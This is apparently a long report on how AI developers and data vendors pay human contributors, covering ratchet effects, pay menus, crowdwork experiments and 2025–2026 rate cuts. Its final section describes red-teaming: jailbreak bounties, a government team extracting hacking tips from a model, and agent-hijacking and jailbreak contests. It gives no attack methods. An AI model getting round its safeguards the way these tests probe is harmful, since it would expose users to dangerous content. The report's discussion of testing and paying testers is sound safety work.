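Separating contributors by cost is easier when there are only two types. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985; published 1988) proved that when costs can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme separates everyone. The earlier menu for costs spread evenly from $10 to $20 shows why. Someone with a cost of $15 who takes the contract meant for a cost of $15.10 loses one cent that week. The developer then believes the cost is $15.10 and pays exactly that for each of 44.9 tasks the next week, so the contributor gains $4.49. Paying more for large workloads doesn't solve the problem, because people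 with slightly higher costs would take the extra money and then quit.

Laffont and Tirole also found that when costs vary little, the buyer should either set nearly everyone the same target or use a very complicated scheme that still groups quite different people together. They favour the single target because it is less sensitive to mistakes about the range of costs. A buyer that can commit to its terms in advance should offer the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what it learned the first time.

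*Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (Dahleh, Horel and Niazi, 2024) finds that with a continuous range of types, far-sighted people act truthfully only if the second-stage terms don't depend on their first-stage behaviour. Penalties for inconsistent behaviour allow more flexible terms. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) shows that people can have a reason to hold back even without private information. If neither side knows how hard a new job is, a worker who secretly slacks makes it look harder, and the employer then offers better terms. This could easily happen with a new kind of rubric.

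### Experiments with and without competition

Charness and colleagues tested the ratchet effect with 159 people in France, mainly students at engineering and business schools. "Firms" rented a food stand to "workers" for a fee. In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 points from high output and 22.5 from low output. The firm saw the worker's output but not their talent, and then set the fee for a second stage that lasted twice as long. A talented worker could earn 70 points in that stage at the low fee but only 34 at the high one. A worker who revealed their talent and then paid the high fee therefore earned 69 points in total, compared with 92.5 for one who hid it and paid the low fee.

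In the group without competition, 93% of talented workers chose high output in practice rounds with no second stage, but only 38% did when there was a second stage. The experiment also included versions in which two firms competed for each worker or two workers competed for each firm.

| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented workers choosing high output at first | 38% | 100% | 88% |
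| Firms charging the high fee after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms charging the high fee after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |

Competition between firms protected talented workers, because they could leave a firm that raised its fee. At least one of the two firms offered them the low fee in 174 of 180 cases. Competition between workers also nearly ended the hiding of talent, because a worker who might soon be replaced gains little by hiding it, but firms took most of the benefit when workers revealed their talent. A vendor with a long waiting list of contributors is closer to this second situation. It may see very little hiding and still be cutting the pay of its most productive people.

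The experiment shows that some people hide their talent when they have a clear reason to, but it was small and simple. Only 14 people played talented workers in the version without competition, and computers played all the less talented ones. Four of the 14 always revealed their talent, while most of the others learned to hide it over the first few rounds. Earlier results were also mixed. According to Charness and colleagues, Chaudhuri found little sign of ratcheting in a 1998 experiment, while Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu found it in 1999 among students and Chinese factory managers once they had some practice. New contributors may therefore reveal more about their costs than experienced ones.

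In *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, Cardella and Depew (2018) paid people piece rates for a real task instead of having them choose between two output levels. They also found strong evidence that workers restrict output. They compared evaluating workers individually with evaluating them as a group, which matters when a vendor sets rates because if next month's rate depends on the average output of 500 contributors, one person who slows down barely affects it but loses pay immediately.

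### Learning from a stream of newcomers

A developer can avoid much of the problem if it learns from one set of people and uses what it learns to set terms for another. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) studies a buyer that knows nothing about workers' costs or skill. In each round, the buyer posts a contract with payments that depend on quality, a random worker arrives, and the buyer sees only the result. It then adjusts the contract for the next worker.

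Learning from contributors' choices while changing the terms is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide each evening between trying new machines and playing the best one found so far. Each possible contract is like one of those machines. The researchers' algorithm groups similar contracts into regions, tries contracts from each, and divides the promising regions more finely. A developer pricing the $24 rubric might start with prices spread from $10 to $20, then concentrate on those near $17.

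They measure performance by regret, which is the profit lost compared with using the best candidate contract from the start. After T rounds, regret is at most of the order of

log T × T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

where d is a measure of how hard the good contracts are to tell apart. If d is 1, and we ignore the slowly growing log T, the guaranteed loss per worker falls with the cube root of the number of workers. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many people, which is a lot even for a large vendor, though actual losses may be much smaller than the guarantee.

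Each worker in this model appears only once and has no reason to mislead the algorithm, but a contributor who returns every week might. Suppose the developer sets a separate price for each person, and someone whose cost is $12 per job refuses $17 to get $20 later. Refusing costs them $5, which they recover after two jobs at the higher price, since each pays $3 more. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that most research on learning contracts assumes either new people each round or a person who thinks only about the current offer. It instead models someone who manipulates an unsuspecting buyer.

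### Identifying a contributor in one round

A menu can speed up learning considerably. *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable menu of many slightly different contracts identifies a person's type in a single round.

Suppose a contract pays $40 for a good rubric and $80 for an excellent one, and lets the contributor adjust the two payments by any dollar amounts whose squares add up to at most one. A contributor whose rubrics are good 60% of the time and excellent 30% of the time earns the most on average by adding 89 cents to the first payment and 45 cents to the second. Someone with those percentages swapped would swap the adjustments. The developer can therefore infer the ratio between the two chances from the contributor's choice, and the adjustments cost only 67 cents on average.

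The method requires a known, finite list of possible types, and the types must differ in the relative chances of the results they produce. The $10 and $20 contributors, whose work is equally good, would choose the same adjustments, so the method cannot tell them apart. It also fails when a contract has only one payment to vary, as with a pass-or-fail bonus. Han and colleagues show that, for some problems of this kind, the buyer can still halve the list of types in each round.

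The proof also assumes that people choose what is best for them under the current menu. In the example, the first contributor would lose only 13 cents by making the second contributor's choice. If that choice led to a better rate next week, a far-sighted contributor would make it. Small differences like this keep the developer's costs down, but they also mean that contributors lose little by misleading the developer.

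### Rate cuts and closures in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented rate cut was on Mercor's Instagram project for Meta, codenamed Musen. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that contractors learned on 11 November 2025 that the project was ending. Business Insider saw an email that gave "project scope changes" as the reason. Mercor then offered them similar work on a project called Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Contractors told Forbes that they had lost access to the project's Slack channel and that the lower offer came within hours.

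The closure surprised people who had recently heard that Musen would last until the end of the year. In the offer email quoted in Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor attributed the lower rate to "steadier task volumes" and higher caps on weekly hours. A contributor who had worked 40 hours at $21 would need 52.5 hours at $16 to earn the same $840. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that a Mercor spokesperson called the information about the closure "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong. The company also stressed that the work is temporary and project-based.

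Other projects stop entirely. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager said it was cancelled. She had been saving for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another job one Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Mercor's *project offboarding* tells contributors that they will lose access to project tools shortly after a project ends but remain eligible for new offers.

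Evidence about Mercor's rivals is thinner. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week reports that Scale AI closed its Dallas team of generalist contractors in October 2025 as it turned to expert work. It also cites an investigation that found effective pay on Outlier, Scale's gig platform, fell from about $50 an hour to about $20.

These cases show that contributors have good reason to doubt that terms will last, but not that anyone hides a low cost. Musen paid by the hour, and the lower rate applied to the whole group, not just to people who had proved unusually fast. The client may have wanted to spend less, or Mercor may have learned that plenty of people would accept $16. One contributor among 5,000 couldn't have prevented the cut by working slowly. Katya responded to insecurity by working as much as she could, which is roughly what the experiment with surplus workers would predict.

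Shrinking time targets, like those of the retail expert in Dzieza's feature, resemble the theory more closely. If a vendor bases the next target on how quickly contributors finished under the last one, they have a reason to use all the time the current target allows. But work could also be slow because the model had improved and the task had become harder. A vendor could test this by promising a random half of its new contributors that their rate and time target won't change. If that half worked faster than the rest at the same quality, the rest were likely hiding how fast they could work.

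### Making the terms last

A published rate guarantee is the most direct remedy. In the two-week example, it raises the developer's profit from $1,650 to $1,700 if contributors believe it. But once low-cost contributors have revealed themselves, breaking the guarantee would earn the developer another $175 per contributor in the second week, so the penalty for breaking it has to be larger than that.

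A guarantee attached to a project's name is weak, because the vendor can close the project and open a similar one. The guarantee should cover the type of work for a stated period, or include a payment if the project closes early. A closing payment of more than $175 to each contributor would remove the developer's reason to reopen the project on worse terms. But the developer would also owe this money when it had no more use for the data, which happens often because the work is irregular.

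Fixed terms can be useful even if they are temporary. Suppose the developer guarantees the menu for eight weeks and leaves the ninth open. Low-cost contributors could still gain $400 in the ninth week by hiding their low costs, but they would have to hide them for eight weeks first. Raising the larger contract from $800 to $850 a week is enough to prevent this without changing either workload. The guarantee has to cover hours or the number of tasks as well as the rate, because a guaranteed rate of $20 a task pays nothing if a contributor gets no tasks.

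Reputation may help where contracts can't. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that a firm dealing with several long-term workers can regain the ability to commit, even if it is their only possible employer, because its relationships with them depend on one another. Contributors who can share information can more easily punish a vendor that breaks its promises. Confidentiality agreements and sudden loss of access to shared channels make this harder.

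A vendor can also keep productivity records away from the people who set rates. Reviewers would still use individual records to check quality, but rate setters would see only averages for large groups, or results from a separate pilot whose members don't join the main project. Pilot members are much like the stream of newcomers in Ho and colleagues' model, because they gain nothing by slowing down to protect a later rate. If the instructions change and each task takes longer, the vendor can run another pilot instead of relying on the times of people whose pay depends on them. Contributors can't see who reads their records, though, so a vendor that tracks their screens may need an outside auditor to convince them that the separation is real.

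## What workers do when they are offered a choice of pay schemes

In theory, a contributor who works quickly will choose to be paid per task, and a slower one will prefer a flat payment. Herbst (2026) tested this prediction in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* on 3,030 Prolific users in the United States. They spent five minutes typing out handwritten sentences, the kind of small job that developers buy to train AI. Herbst collected the data in 2024, and the participants didn't know until afterwards that they were in an experiment.

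### Three cents a sentence, or a flat payment

Everyone received $1 for accepting the job. A control group of 302 people also earned 3 cents for each sentence they typed correctly. The other 2,728 could choose between the 3 cents per sentence and a flat payment. They were randomly assigned to 17 groups, with flat payments ranging from $0.10 to $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. The average person typed 19 correct sentences, worth 58 cents, or $7 an hour.

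Forty-nine percent of the people with a choice took the flat payment. Before they began typing, Herbst gave a random half of those who had accepted less than $1.75 a surprise raise to $1.75, so some people who had accepted very different offers worked for the same pay. The table gives the hourly value of what people typed, at 3 cents per correct sentence. Its flat-pay figures include only people who ended up with the full $1.75.

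| Flat offer, per hour | Share taking it | Output on flat pay | Output on the piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | – | – | $7.28 |
| $1.20 to $3.00 | 21% | $4.62 | $7.66 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | about 48% | $6.04 | $7.87 |
| $10.80 to $21.00 | 74% | $6.56 | $7.84 |

Workers sorted themselves as the theory predicts. Only the slowest typists tended to accept the lowest flat offers, and higher offers attracted faster people. Those who kept the piece rate typed more than the control group, which included people of every speed. The evidence for sorting is stronger among workers who took flat pay, because the output of those who kept the piece rate hardly changed as the flat offer rose.

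People on flat pay typed less partly because they were slower to begin with and partly because they made less effort. Herbst could measure the loss of effort because people were assigned to groups at random. Whichever pay they chose, people in the groups with the most generous flat offers typed an average of $6.84 worth an hour, 44 cents less than the control group. If the 74% who took flat pay caused the whole drop, they typed about 59 cents' worth less an hour on average. Herbst's estimate from all the groups is 61 cents, or 8.7% of average output, which is fewer than two sentences in five minutes.

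The people who took the lowest offers would have typed roughly $5.85 worth an hour on the piece rate, although the margin of error is wide. We estimate this from the control group's average of $7.28, which covers both the kind of people who accept such offers and the kind who refuse them. If the 79% who refused type $7.66 worth an hour, the other 21% must type about $1.81 less than that to produce the control group's average.

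A vendor couldn't have identified the fast typists from their profiles, because adjusting for employment, platform experience, age, gender and ethnicity removed only about a sixth of the pattern among people on flat pay.

### What the choice was worth

Suppose a buyer values each correct sentence at the 3 cents it would otherwise pay. People who accepted the lowest flat offers produced work worth $4.62 an hour for at most $3, so the buyer gained at least $1.62 an hour on each of them. Averaged over everyone who was offered the choice, the gain was at least 34 cents an hour, or about 2% of total pay including the $1 that everybody received. With the most generous flat offers, the buyer paid at least $10.80 an hour for work worth $6.56 and would have done far better with the piece rate alone.

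The small saving came from contributors' earnings, since people who could have made about $5.85 an hour on the piece rate accepted $3 or less. Some may have wanted to know in advance what they would earn. Others probably misjudged their speed or didn't think about it for long. At the other end of the range, some people certainly made mistakes, because they turned down $1.75 when the highest score in the experiment, 52 sentences, was worth $1.56.

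Herbst was mainly interested in a loss to the whole market. Suppose one typist produces work worth $5 an hour and would accept a flat wage of $5, while another produces $7 and would accept $6.50. A buyer could profitably pay the faster typist $6.50. But if it advertises that wage, both will apply, their output will average $6, and the buyer will lose an average of 50 cents an hour per typist. The faster typist therefore stays on the piece rate, although flat pay would have suited both her and the buyer.

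Herbst estimates from the choices in the experiment that 55% of workers would be on flat pay if buyers knew everyone's type, but only 49% would be on flat pay in a competitive market where buyers don't know. The resulting loss is 5 cents per hour of work, less than 1% of what the average person produced. Herbst multiplies this by a rough count of the hours spent worldwide on online clerical work and gets $1.6 billion a year. The 5 cents is the more reliable number, but it is a difference between two whole markets, not an estimate of how much a single developer would save by offering a menu.

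### Why people on flat pay kept working

In the earlier model, where contributors chose between two bonuses, some took guaranteed pay and stopped being careful altogether. Herbst's typists could have taken the flat payment and typed almost nothing, but their output fell by less than a tenth on average. One likely reason is that a client on Prolific can reject bad work. The worker then loses the payment, and their approval rating falls, which can shut them out of later jobs.

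Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured how much the fear of being refused payment affects workers' performance. They paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find 20 spelling errors they had planted in an article. Everyone was due 50 cents, but the researchers promised half of them that they would get it if they found a single error. Among people who weren't offered a bonus, those who got this promise found 1.5 fewer errors on average than those who didn't. A payment that looks flat therefore rewards performance to some extent if people think the buyer might refuse to pay.

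A menu that includes flat pay needs this threat. If a vendor completely guaranteed the flat option, effort would probably fall by more than the 8.7% Herbst measured. Contributors on hourly pay also know they can be removed from a project, and this may do more to keep them careful than anything in the contract.

The workers most reluctant to take flat pay seem to have cut their effort most once they had it. Herbst suggests that people who don't mind uncertain pay may also worry less about a bad review. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, persuading the last few piece-rate workers to take flat pay would cost a buyer more than the average figures imply.

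### Caution and confidence

Workers' choice of pay scheme depends on more than their productivity. In Herbst's experiment, women's typing was worth about 57 cents more per hour than men's, but their odds of choosing flat pay were about a third higher than those of men with similar backgrounds who faced the same offer. A vendor that assumed workers who prefer flat pay are slow would have misjudged many of these women.

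Thomas Dohmen and Armin Falk found the same mixture of motives in a laboratory, as reported in *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (2011). They measured how productive each person was, then let people choose between fixed pay and one kind of variable pay (a piece rate, a tournament or a share of a team's revenue). People on variable pay produced more, mostly because the more productive people had chosen it. Gender, attitudes to risk and how people rated themselves relative to others also influenced the choice. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmen and Falk (2006) found that variable pay attracted men more than women, partly because of attitudes to risk.

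People who rate themselves highly may be right, but those who overrate themselves have a reason to choose high-powered pay. For example, a typist who expects to finish 30 sentences will turn down a flat 75 cents, but will earn only 60 cents if they finish 20. The buyer then pays 15 cents less than on flat pay, but would be wrong to conclude from the choice that this person types quickly. Overconfidence may explain why some of Herbst's participants refused flat payments larger than anyone earned by typing. But Herbst didn't ask people how well they expected to do, so carelessness is an equally good explanation.

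Other workers are too cautious. Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall offered Uber drivers the chance to keep more of each fare for a fixed weekly fee. By Herbst's calculation from their results, drivers who accepted brought in about $736 a week in fares and those who refused brought in about $524, so the busier drivers chose the higher-powered contract. But refusing was often a mistake. Those who refused and still drove would have gained $115 on average by accepting.

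A vendor learns something about a contributor's speed from seeing them choose hourly pay, but the choice also depends on how much they dislike risk and how well they know their own abilities. For example, a fast but cautious contributor and a slow but overconfident one may each choose the contract meant for the other.

### When a firm changes everyone's pay

People can also sort themselves by deciding which firm to work for. The best-known case is Safelite, an American windshield replacement company that switched from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. Edward Lazear's working paper *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) put the gain in output at about 20% to 36%, depending on what the calculation held constant. Lazear later raised the figure to 44% per worker, based on about 3,000 workers over 19 months. ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with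 Profit Sharing* reproduces Lazear's summary, which attributes about half of this gain to the average worker producing more and most of the rest to hiring and keeping more productive people.

The effort gain alone is more than twice the loss Herbst found with flat pay. Part of the difference may be that people can easily concentrate for five minutes however they are paid, whereas Safelite's workers had all day to slow down. Herbst also expects flat pay to cause larger losses in longer and more tiring jobs, and writing rubrics for several hours is one of those.

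New workers also improve with practice, which makes it hard to judge a pay scheme from their first weeks. Shaw and Lazear found that output at an auto glass company was 53% higher after a year than at the start. Workers who stayed longest had higher output and learned faster early on. If a vendor compared this month's newcomers on one contract with last year's recruits on another, the difference in output would mostly reflect experience.

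### How much a French survey office lost by keeping pay simple

A developer also wants to know how much a perfect menu would improve on the simple contract it already uses. D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, estimated this for Insee, the French national statistics office. Insee's interviewers visited households to persuade them to answer a survey, and received a little under €5 for each household on their list plus a bonus for each completed interview. Insee raised the bonus from about €20.20 in 2001 and 2002 to €22.90 in 2003. The share of family households interviewed rose from 79–80% to 83%.

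The interviewers had no menu to choose from. The researchers used a 13% increase in the bonus to work out how quickly the cost of effort rises. Suppose the interviewer in the middle of the ranking completes 80% of their interviews at the old bonus and 84% at the new one. People increase their effort until a little more would cost them as much as it earns, so for this interviewer, a little more effort must cost 13% more at 84% than at 80%. The researchers can then take the interviewer who already completed 84% at the old bonus and see what percentage that person completed at the new one, which gives the next point on the curve. They obtained 14 points this way and filled in the rest of the curve with formulas that fitted those points.

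They also needed to know what an interview was worth to Insee. They assumed Insee had picked the best flat bonus it could, which implies a value of about €111 per interview in 2003. They used that figure to calculate Insee's surplus (the value of the completed interviews minus what it would have paid for them) under contracts it never used.

| Contract | Surplus per household | Share of households interviewed |
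|---|---|---|
| Insee knows each interviewer's costs | €103.0 | 99% |
| Best payment schedule without that knowledge | €80.9 | 93% |
| Same bonus for every interview | €68.3 | 83% |

Insee lost about €13 per household by using the simple bonus, or 16% of the €80.90 it could have made with the best schedule. It lost about €22 more because it didn't know each interviewer's costs, or 22% of the €103 it could have made with full information. The two percentages can't be added because they have different bases.

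The best schedule would work like the menu of workloads, since each interviewer would choose a point on it. By the estimates in the table, Insee would interview 93% of households instead of 83%, and its payments would fall from about €24 to about €22 per household. D'Haultfœuille and Février calculate that only the least efficient 4.2% of interviewers would have been better off under this schedule. In the model, nobody leaves when the terms get worse, but in practice some interviewers might.

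Insee could instead have set bonuses using what it already knew about its interviewers. The researchers calculated separate bonuses, ranging from €20.20 to €25.50, for people with different amounts of experience in different kinds of area. These would have raised surplus by only 0.15%, partly because these traits were poor predictors of who found the work hard.

All these results come from a model, not a trial of the better contracts. Estimates for other firms vary widely. D'Haultfœuille and Février cite one study in which simple contracts lost only 3% and another in which they lost about half.

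Unlike Safelite, Insee doesn't seem to have attracted better people by paying more. The test was weak, because it relied on 240 interviewers who worked on the survey only before or only after the change. Insee also used the same pool of interviewers for all its surveys, so a higher bonus was unlikely to bring in anyone new. A data vendor that recruits constantly is more like Safelite, so its pay scheme will probably affect who applies.

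Insee could also easily count completed interviews. In the model, being unable to watch the interviewers at work reduced Insee's surplus by less than 0.01%, because it could infer each person's effort from the number of interviews they completed. The number of rubrics someone completes is a less reliable measure of effort, since they can finish many by doing them badly.

### Which tasks respond to a bonus

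A menu of different bonuses can affect quality only if people can do better work by trying harder. Ho and colleagues found that how much effort helps varies a great deal between tasks. In the spelling experiment, people offered an extra $1 for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found caught 1.3 more errors on average than people offered no bonus. Giving everyone the extra $1 regardless of performance worked about as well, but cost $1.50 per person instead of 97 cents.

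The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A $1 bonus had a clear effect, but 5 cents had no visible effect. Targets of 25% and 75% of the errors that others had found both worked, but people who had to find all of those errors did no better than people without a bonus, perhaps because some gave up. People with the 25% target couldn't know when they had done enough, and they found 1.9 more errors than people told to find "at least 5", although the two targets were nearly the same with 20 planted errors.

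Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, but had no clear effect on how accurately people transcribed handwriting or recordings of speakers with strong accents. Most people could already read the handwriting, and trying harder didn't much help those who couldn't make out a word in a recording.

This is compatible with Herbst's experiment, in which people also copied handwriting and the piece rate raised their output. Herbst counted how many sentences people typed correctly in five minutes, while Ho and colleagues measured accuracy on two fixed passages. People can type faster if they want to, even when they can't read the words any better. For the same reason, a bonus might lead a contributor to complete more preference comparisons without making the judgements more accurate.

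Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate before paying for quality, to see whether people who spend longer do better work. In the spelling task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, while time and accuracy were unrelated in both kinds of transcription. This check is less reliable now than in 2015, because a contributor can paste an article into a chatbot and get back a list of spelling errors. Chatbot users weren't noticeably faster in Xu and Malkin's study, so time spent may no longer indicate effort.

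### People who stop at a round number

The menu of workloads lets a developer infer a contributor's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they will work, from where they stop. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, tried this kind of inference on Mechanical Turk. People clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen in blocks of ten clicks. Each block paid slightly less than the one before, and they could stop after any block. Someone who stops when the next block would take six seconds and pay a sixth of a cent is turning down about $1 an hour, so their reservation wage is roughly that much.

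The median reservation wage across two experiments was $1.38 an hour. That figure is out of date, because the people who take such jobs and what they expect to earn have changed since 2010. The researchers' checks on the method are still useful, however, and the method did poorly in both checks.

In one experiment, the bars were further apart for some people, so a block took them 11 seconds instead of 6. They should have stopped sooner because each block paid much less for their time, but both groups did about 20 blocks. In the other experiment, some people could earn up to 10 cents in total and others up to 30 cents for identical work. If everyone had stopped at their reservation wage, the estimated reservation wages should have been the same for both groups. The estimates were 71 cents an hour for the lower-paid group and $1.56 for the higher-paid group, because people on the lower rates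 kept going longer than they should have.

Horton and Chilton attribute this to some people working towards a target. Of the 99 people on the higher rates, 33 stopped at a total that, in whole cents, was a multiple of five, although only 22% of the possible totals were multiples of five. Others continued to 29 cents, trying to earn 30 cents, which the pay formula approached but never reached.

People had little reason to calculate carefully when only a few cents were at stake, but they might do so for $800. Herbst also looked for a kind of target earning, in which people who had turned down a flat payment would work until they had just beaten it, and found no sign of this. But a contributor who needs $800 for rent might well choose 50 tasks for $800 over 30 tasks for $600, whatever each task costs them. If the developer then concluded that their cost was $10 a task and cut their pay to match,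 it could lose someone whose cost was really $15.

### A trial of a menu for human data

None of these experiments shows whether a menu would lower the cost of good human data. Herbst compared offering a choice of pay schemes with offering only a piece rate, but a computer marked the sentences, and no group was offered only flat pay. Ho and colleagues measured quality but assigned people to pay schemes instead of letting them choose. A vendor could test a menu's effect on the cost of good data in an ordinary project.

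Suppose the work is writing rubrics, and the vendor divides new contributors at random into three groups:

- $50 an hour
- $30 an hour plus $40 for each finished rubric
- a choice between the two

Someone who takes two hours over a rubric earns $100 under either contract. Faster people do better with the payment per rubric and slower people with the hourly rate. The vendor should compare the group offered a choice with the cheaper of the two single-contract groups, because a menu is only worthwhile if it beats the best single contract.

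Reviewers would grade a random sample of each contributor's rubrics without knowing how the contributor was paid. The sample has to be the same size for everyone, and the vendor should draw it after the work is finished so that contributors can't take extra care with only the rubrics that will be graded. For part of the sample, the vendor could also test whether answers that experts prefer score higher under the rubric.

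The main result would be the total cost per rubric that passes. It should include pay, reviewers' time, the cost of replacing failed work and the time staff spend explaining the contracts. It should also cover everyone who received an offer, including people who declined it or left halfway. Otherwise, a contract that drove away most of its contributors could look cheap because the vendor had counted only those who stayed.

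A small trial could detect only a large saving. In Herbst's experiment, the standard deviation of output across people was about 44% of the average. If the cost of a good rubric varied as much across contributors, the vendor would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving. To detect a 2% saving, which is about what the menu for evenly spread costs achieved in theory, it would need about 7,500 in each group. Mercor's video-tagging project, with roughly 5,000 people, would have been too small. A short test before the trial would reduce the number of people needed, because the vendor could adjust for each person's initial productivity.

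The same test could measure overconfidence. Before choosing a contract, contributors would predict how long a rubric will take them, and the vendor would compare that prediction with the actual time. The vendor would have to promise in writing that neither the test nor the choice of contract would affect anyone's later pay. Otherwise, contributors would have the same reason to hide their speed as the workers in the ratchet experiments had. The test should run for at least several weeks so that people have time to learn the work.

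The vendor could borrow Herbst's surprise raise to find out whether a contract attracts better people or makes the same people work harder. It would offer half of the workers who have a choice an hourly rate of $50 and the other half $55. Before work started, it would raise everyone who had accepted $50 to $55. Any difference between the two groups of hourly workers would then come from who had accepted each offer, and nobody would get worse terms than they had agreed to.

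The vendor should repeat the trial on preference comparisons, with a bonus for golden questions in place of the payment per rubric. Gottlieb and Moreira's theorem gives little reason to expect a menu to save money there, so contributors' dislike of risk would be one likely reason for any savings. Contributors in every group should also judge some of the same pairs of answers, so the vendor can see whether people who choose different contracts prefer different answers.

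## Paying red-teamers and safety evaluators

A red-teamer may work carefully for a week and find nothing, because serious failures are rare in a well-defended model, whereas a rubric writer who works just as carefully produces several rubrics. When a red-teamer reports no findings, the developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the tester was idle. Findings also differ greatly in value. A failure that exposes instructions for a biological weapon matters far more than a dozen that produce rude language, and a second report of a known failure is worth almost nothing.

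### How developers and institutes buy tests

The simplest arrangement is hourly pay, such as the $90 an hour on AITraining.jobs's rate card. *Senior Software Engineer*, a listing from the vendor Surge AI, offers $100 to $150 or more for building environments and benchmarks for training and testing coding agents. Governments also have their own testers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, which got hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

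A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak that worked on five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme private and ongoing. Testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and any award for partial success is at the company's discretion.

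In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic campaigns with maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000. The reward rose with how many of eight questions a tester got the model to answer.

The main public programmes cover other kinds of failure. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched one that excludes jailbreaks but pays for reports of failures such as an outsider taking over a user's AI agent. The takeover must work in at least half of attempts. This rule keeps reviewers from investigating flukes, but a failure that occurs a tenth of the time earns nothing, even though an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's security bounty, under its May 2026 terms, also excludes jailbreaks. It pays only for the first of any duplicate reports, and only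 once for flaws that share a cause.

AI safety bug bounty programmes may pay out very little. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum essay, reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six findings, and that recent rewards averaged $250, the programme's minimum. According to the essay, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may have been looking, or OpenAI may have judged reports harshly. Outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish the reports it rejected.

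Contests attract far more people. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in spring 2025, with money from the UK institute and several AI developers. Half went to the people who broke the most models on the most forbidden behaviours. The contest set aside another $45,000 to split among successful breaks, and $25,800 for the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a round. Each participant could count only one break for each pairing of model and behaviour, but different participants could earn money for the same pairing.

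Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts and found 62,000 breaks. The sponsors therefore paid less than ten cents per attempt. Only 161 of the thousands of entrants won any money. The top ten each received between about $2,600 and $9,300, plus a fast track to job interviews. The top five all had 924 breaks, presumably because they had run out of targets, and speed decided their order. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with its largest prize pool yet.

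### Paying people to write and take the tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays skilled people, called "baseliners", to attempt the same tasks as the models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Reviewers could check recordings of their screens and audio for cheating. The researchers kept 286 of about 460 attempts, excluding failures, attempts at tasks they didn't need, and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use.

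The pay scheme affects what the test measures. Suppose five people attempt a task, and three succeed after two, four and eight hours while two give up after ten. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times, which is four hours here. A model that completes the task gets credit for four hours of human work, although the average professional would need longer. A bonus for beating others on speed could widen this gap, because slower people have less reason to finish.

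METR has also bought the tasks themselves. In its *Bounty* notice, updated in February 2024, METR offered a 10% chance of $200 for an idea that it developed further and $200 for a full specification. For a finished task, it offered three times the cost of having a person do the task, plus a bonus for quality. The base payment for a task that takes ten hours at $100 an hour would be $3,000. A writer who persuaded METR that the same task took 15 hours would gain another $1,500, so the buyer needs an independent estimate of the time.

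*GPQA*, a 2023 benchmark of graduate-level science questions by David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues, based bonuses on how people answered questions that only specialists could check. Question writers earned more when other experts answered correctly and when skilled people from different fields answered incorrectly despite having web access. The people answering also earned bonuses for correct answers.

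The balance between the writer's two bonuses matters. The table uses invented amounts, with two experts and three outsiders answering each question.

| Question | $20 per expert right, $20 per outsider wrong | $40 per expert right, $10 per outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and sound | $100 | $110 |
| Easy and sound | $40 | $80 |
| Wrong answer key, so everyone is marked wrong | $60 | $30 |

With equal bonuses, a writer who has run out of hard questions earns more by submitting a faulty question than an easy one. The second scheme corrects this. The outsiders also need a reason to try, because every question looks hard if they guess at random. In 2026, a developer would also have to stop them from asking a chatbot.

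### A week's pay or a bounty

Suppose a developer offers red-teamers a choice between $2,400 for a week's work and a bounty that pays $25,000 for a confirmed finding and nothing otherwise. Let p be a tester's estimate of their chance of success, and c what a week of searching costs them. If they would search equally hard either way and don't mind risk, they expect to gain $2,400 − c from the weekly rate and $25,000p − c from the bounty. The c cancels, so they prefer the bounty when p is above 2,400/25,000, or 9.6%.

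The menu therefore sorts testers by how likely they think they are to succeed, but doesn't reveal which of them have low costs. Cost still determines who takes part. Someone who could earn $4,000 elsewhere that week will turn down the weekly rate, but will take the bounty if p is high enough.

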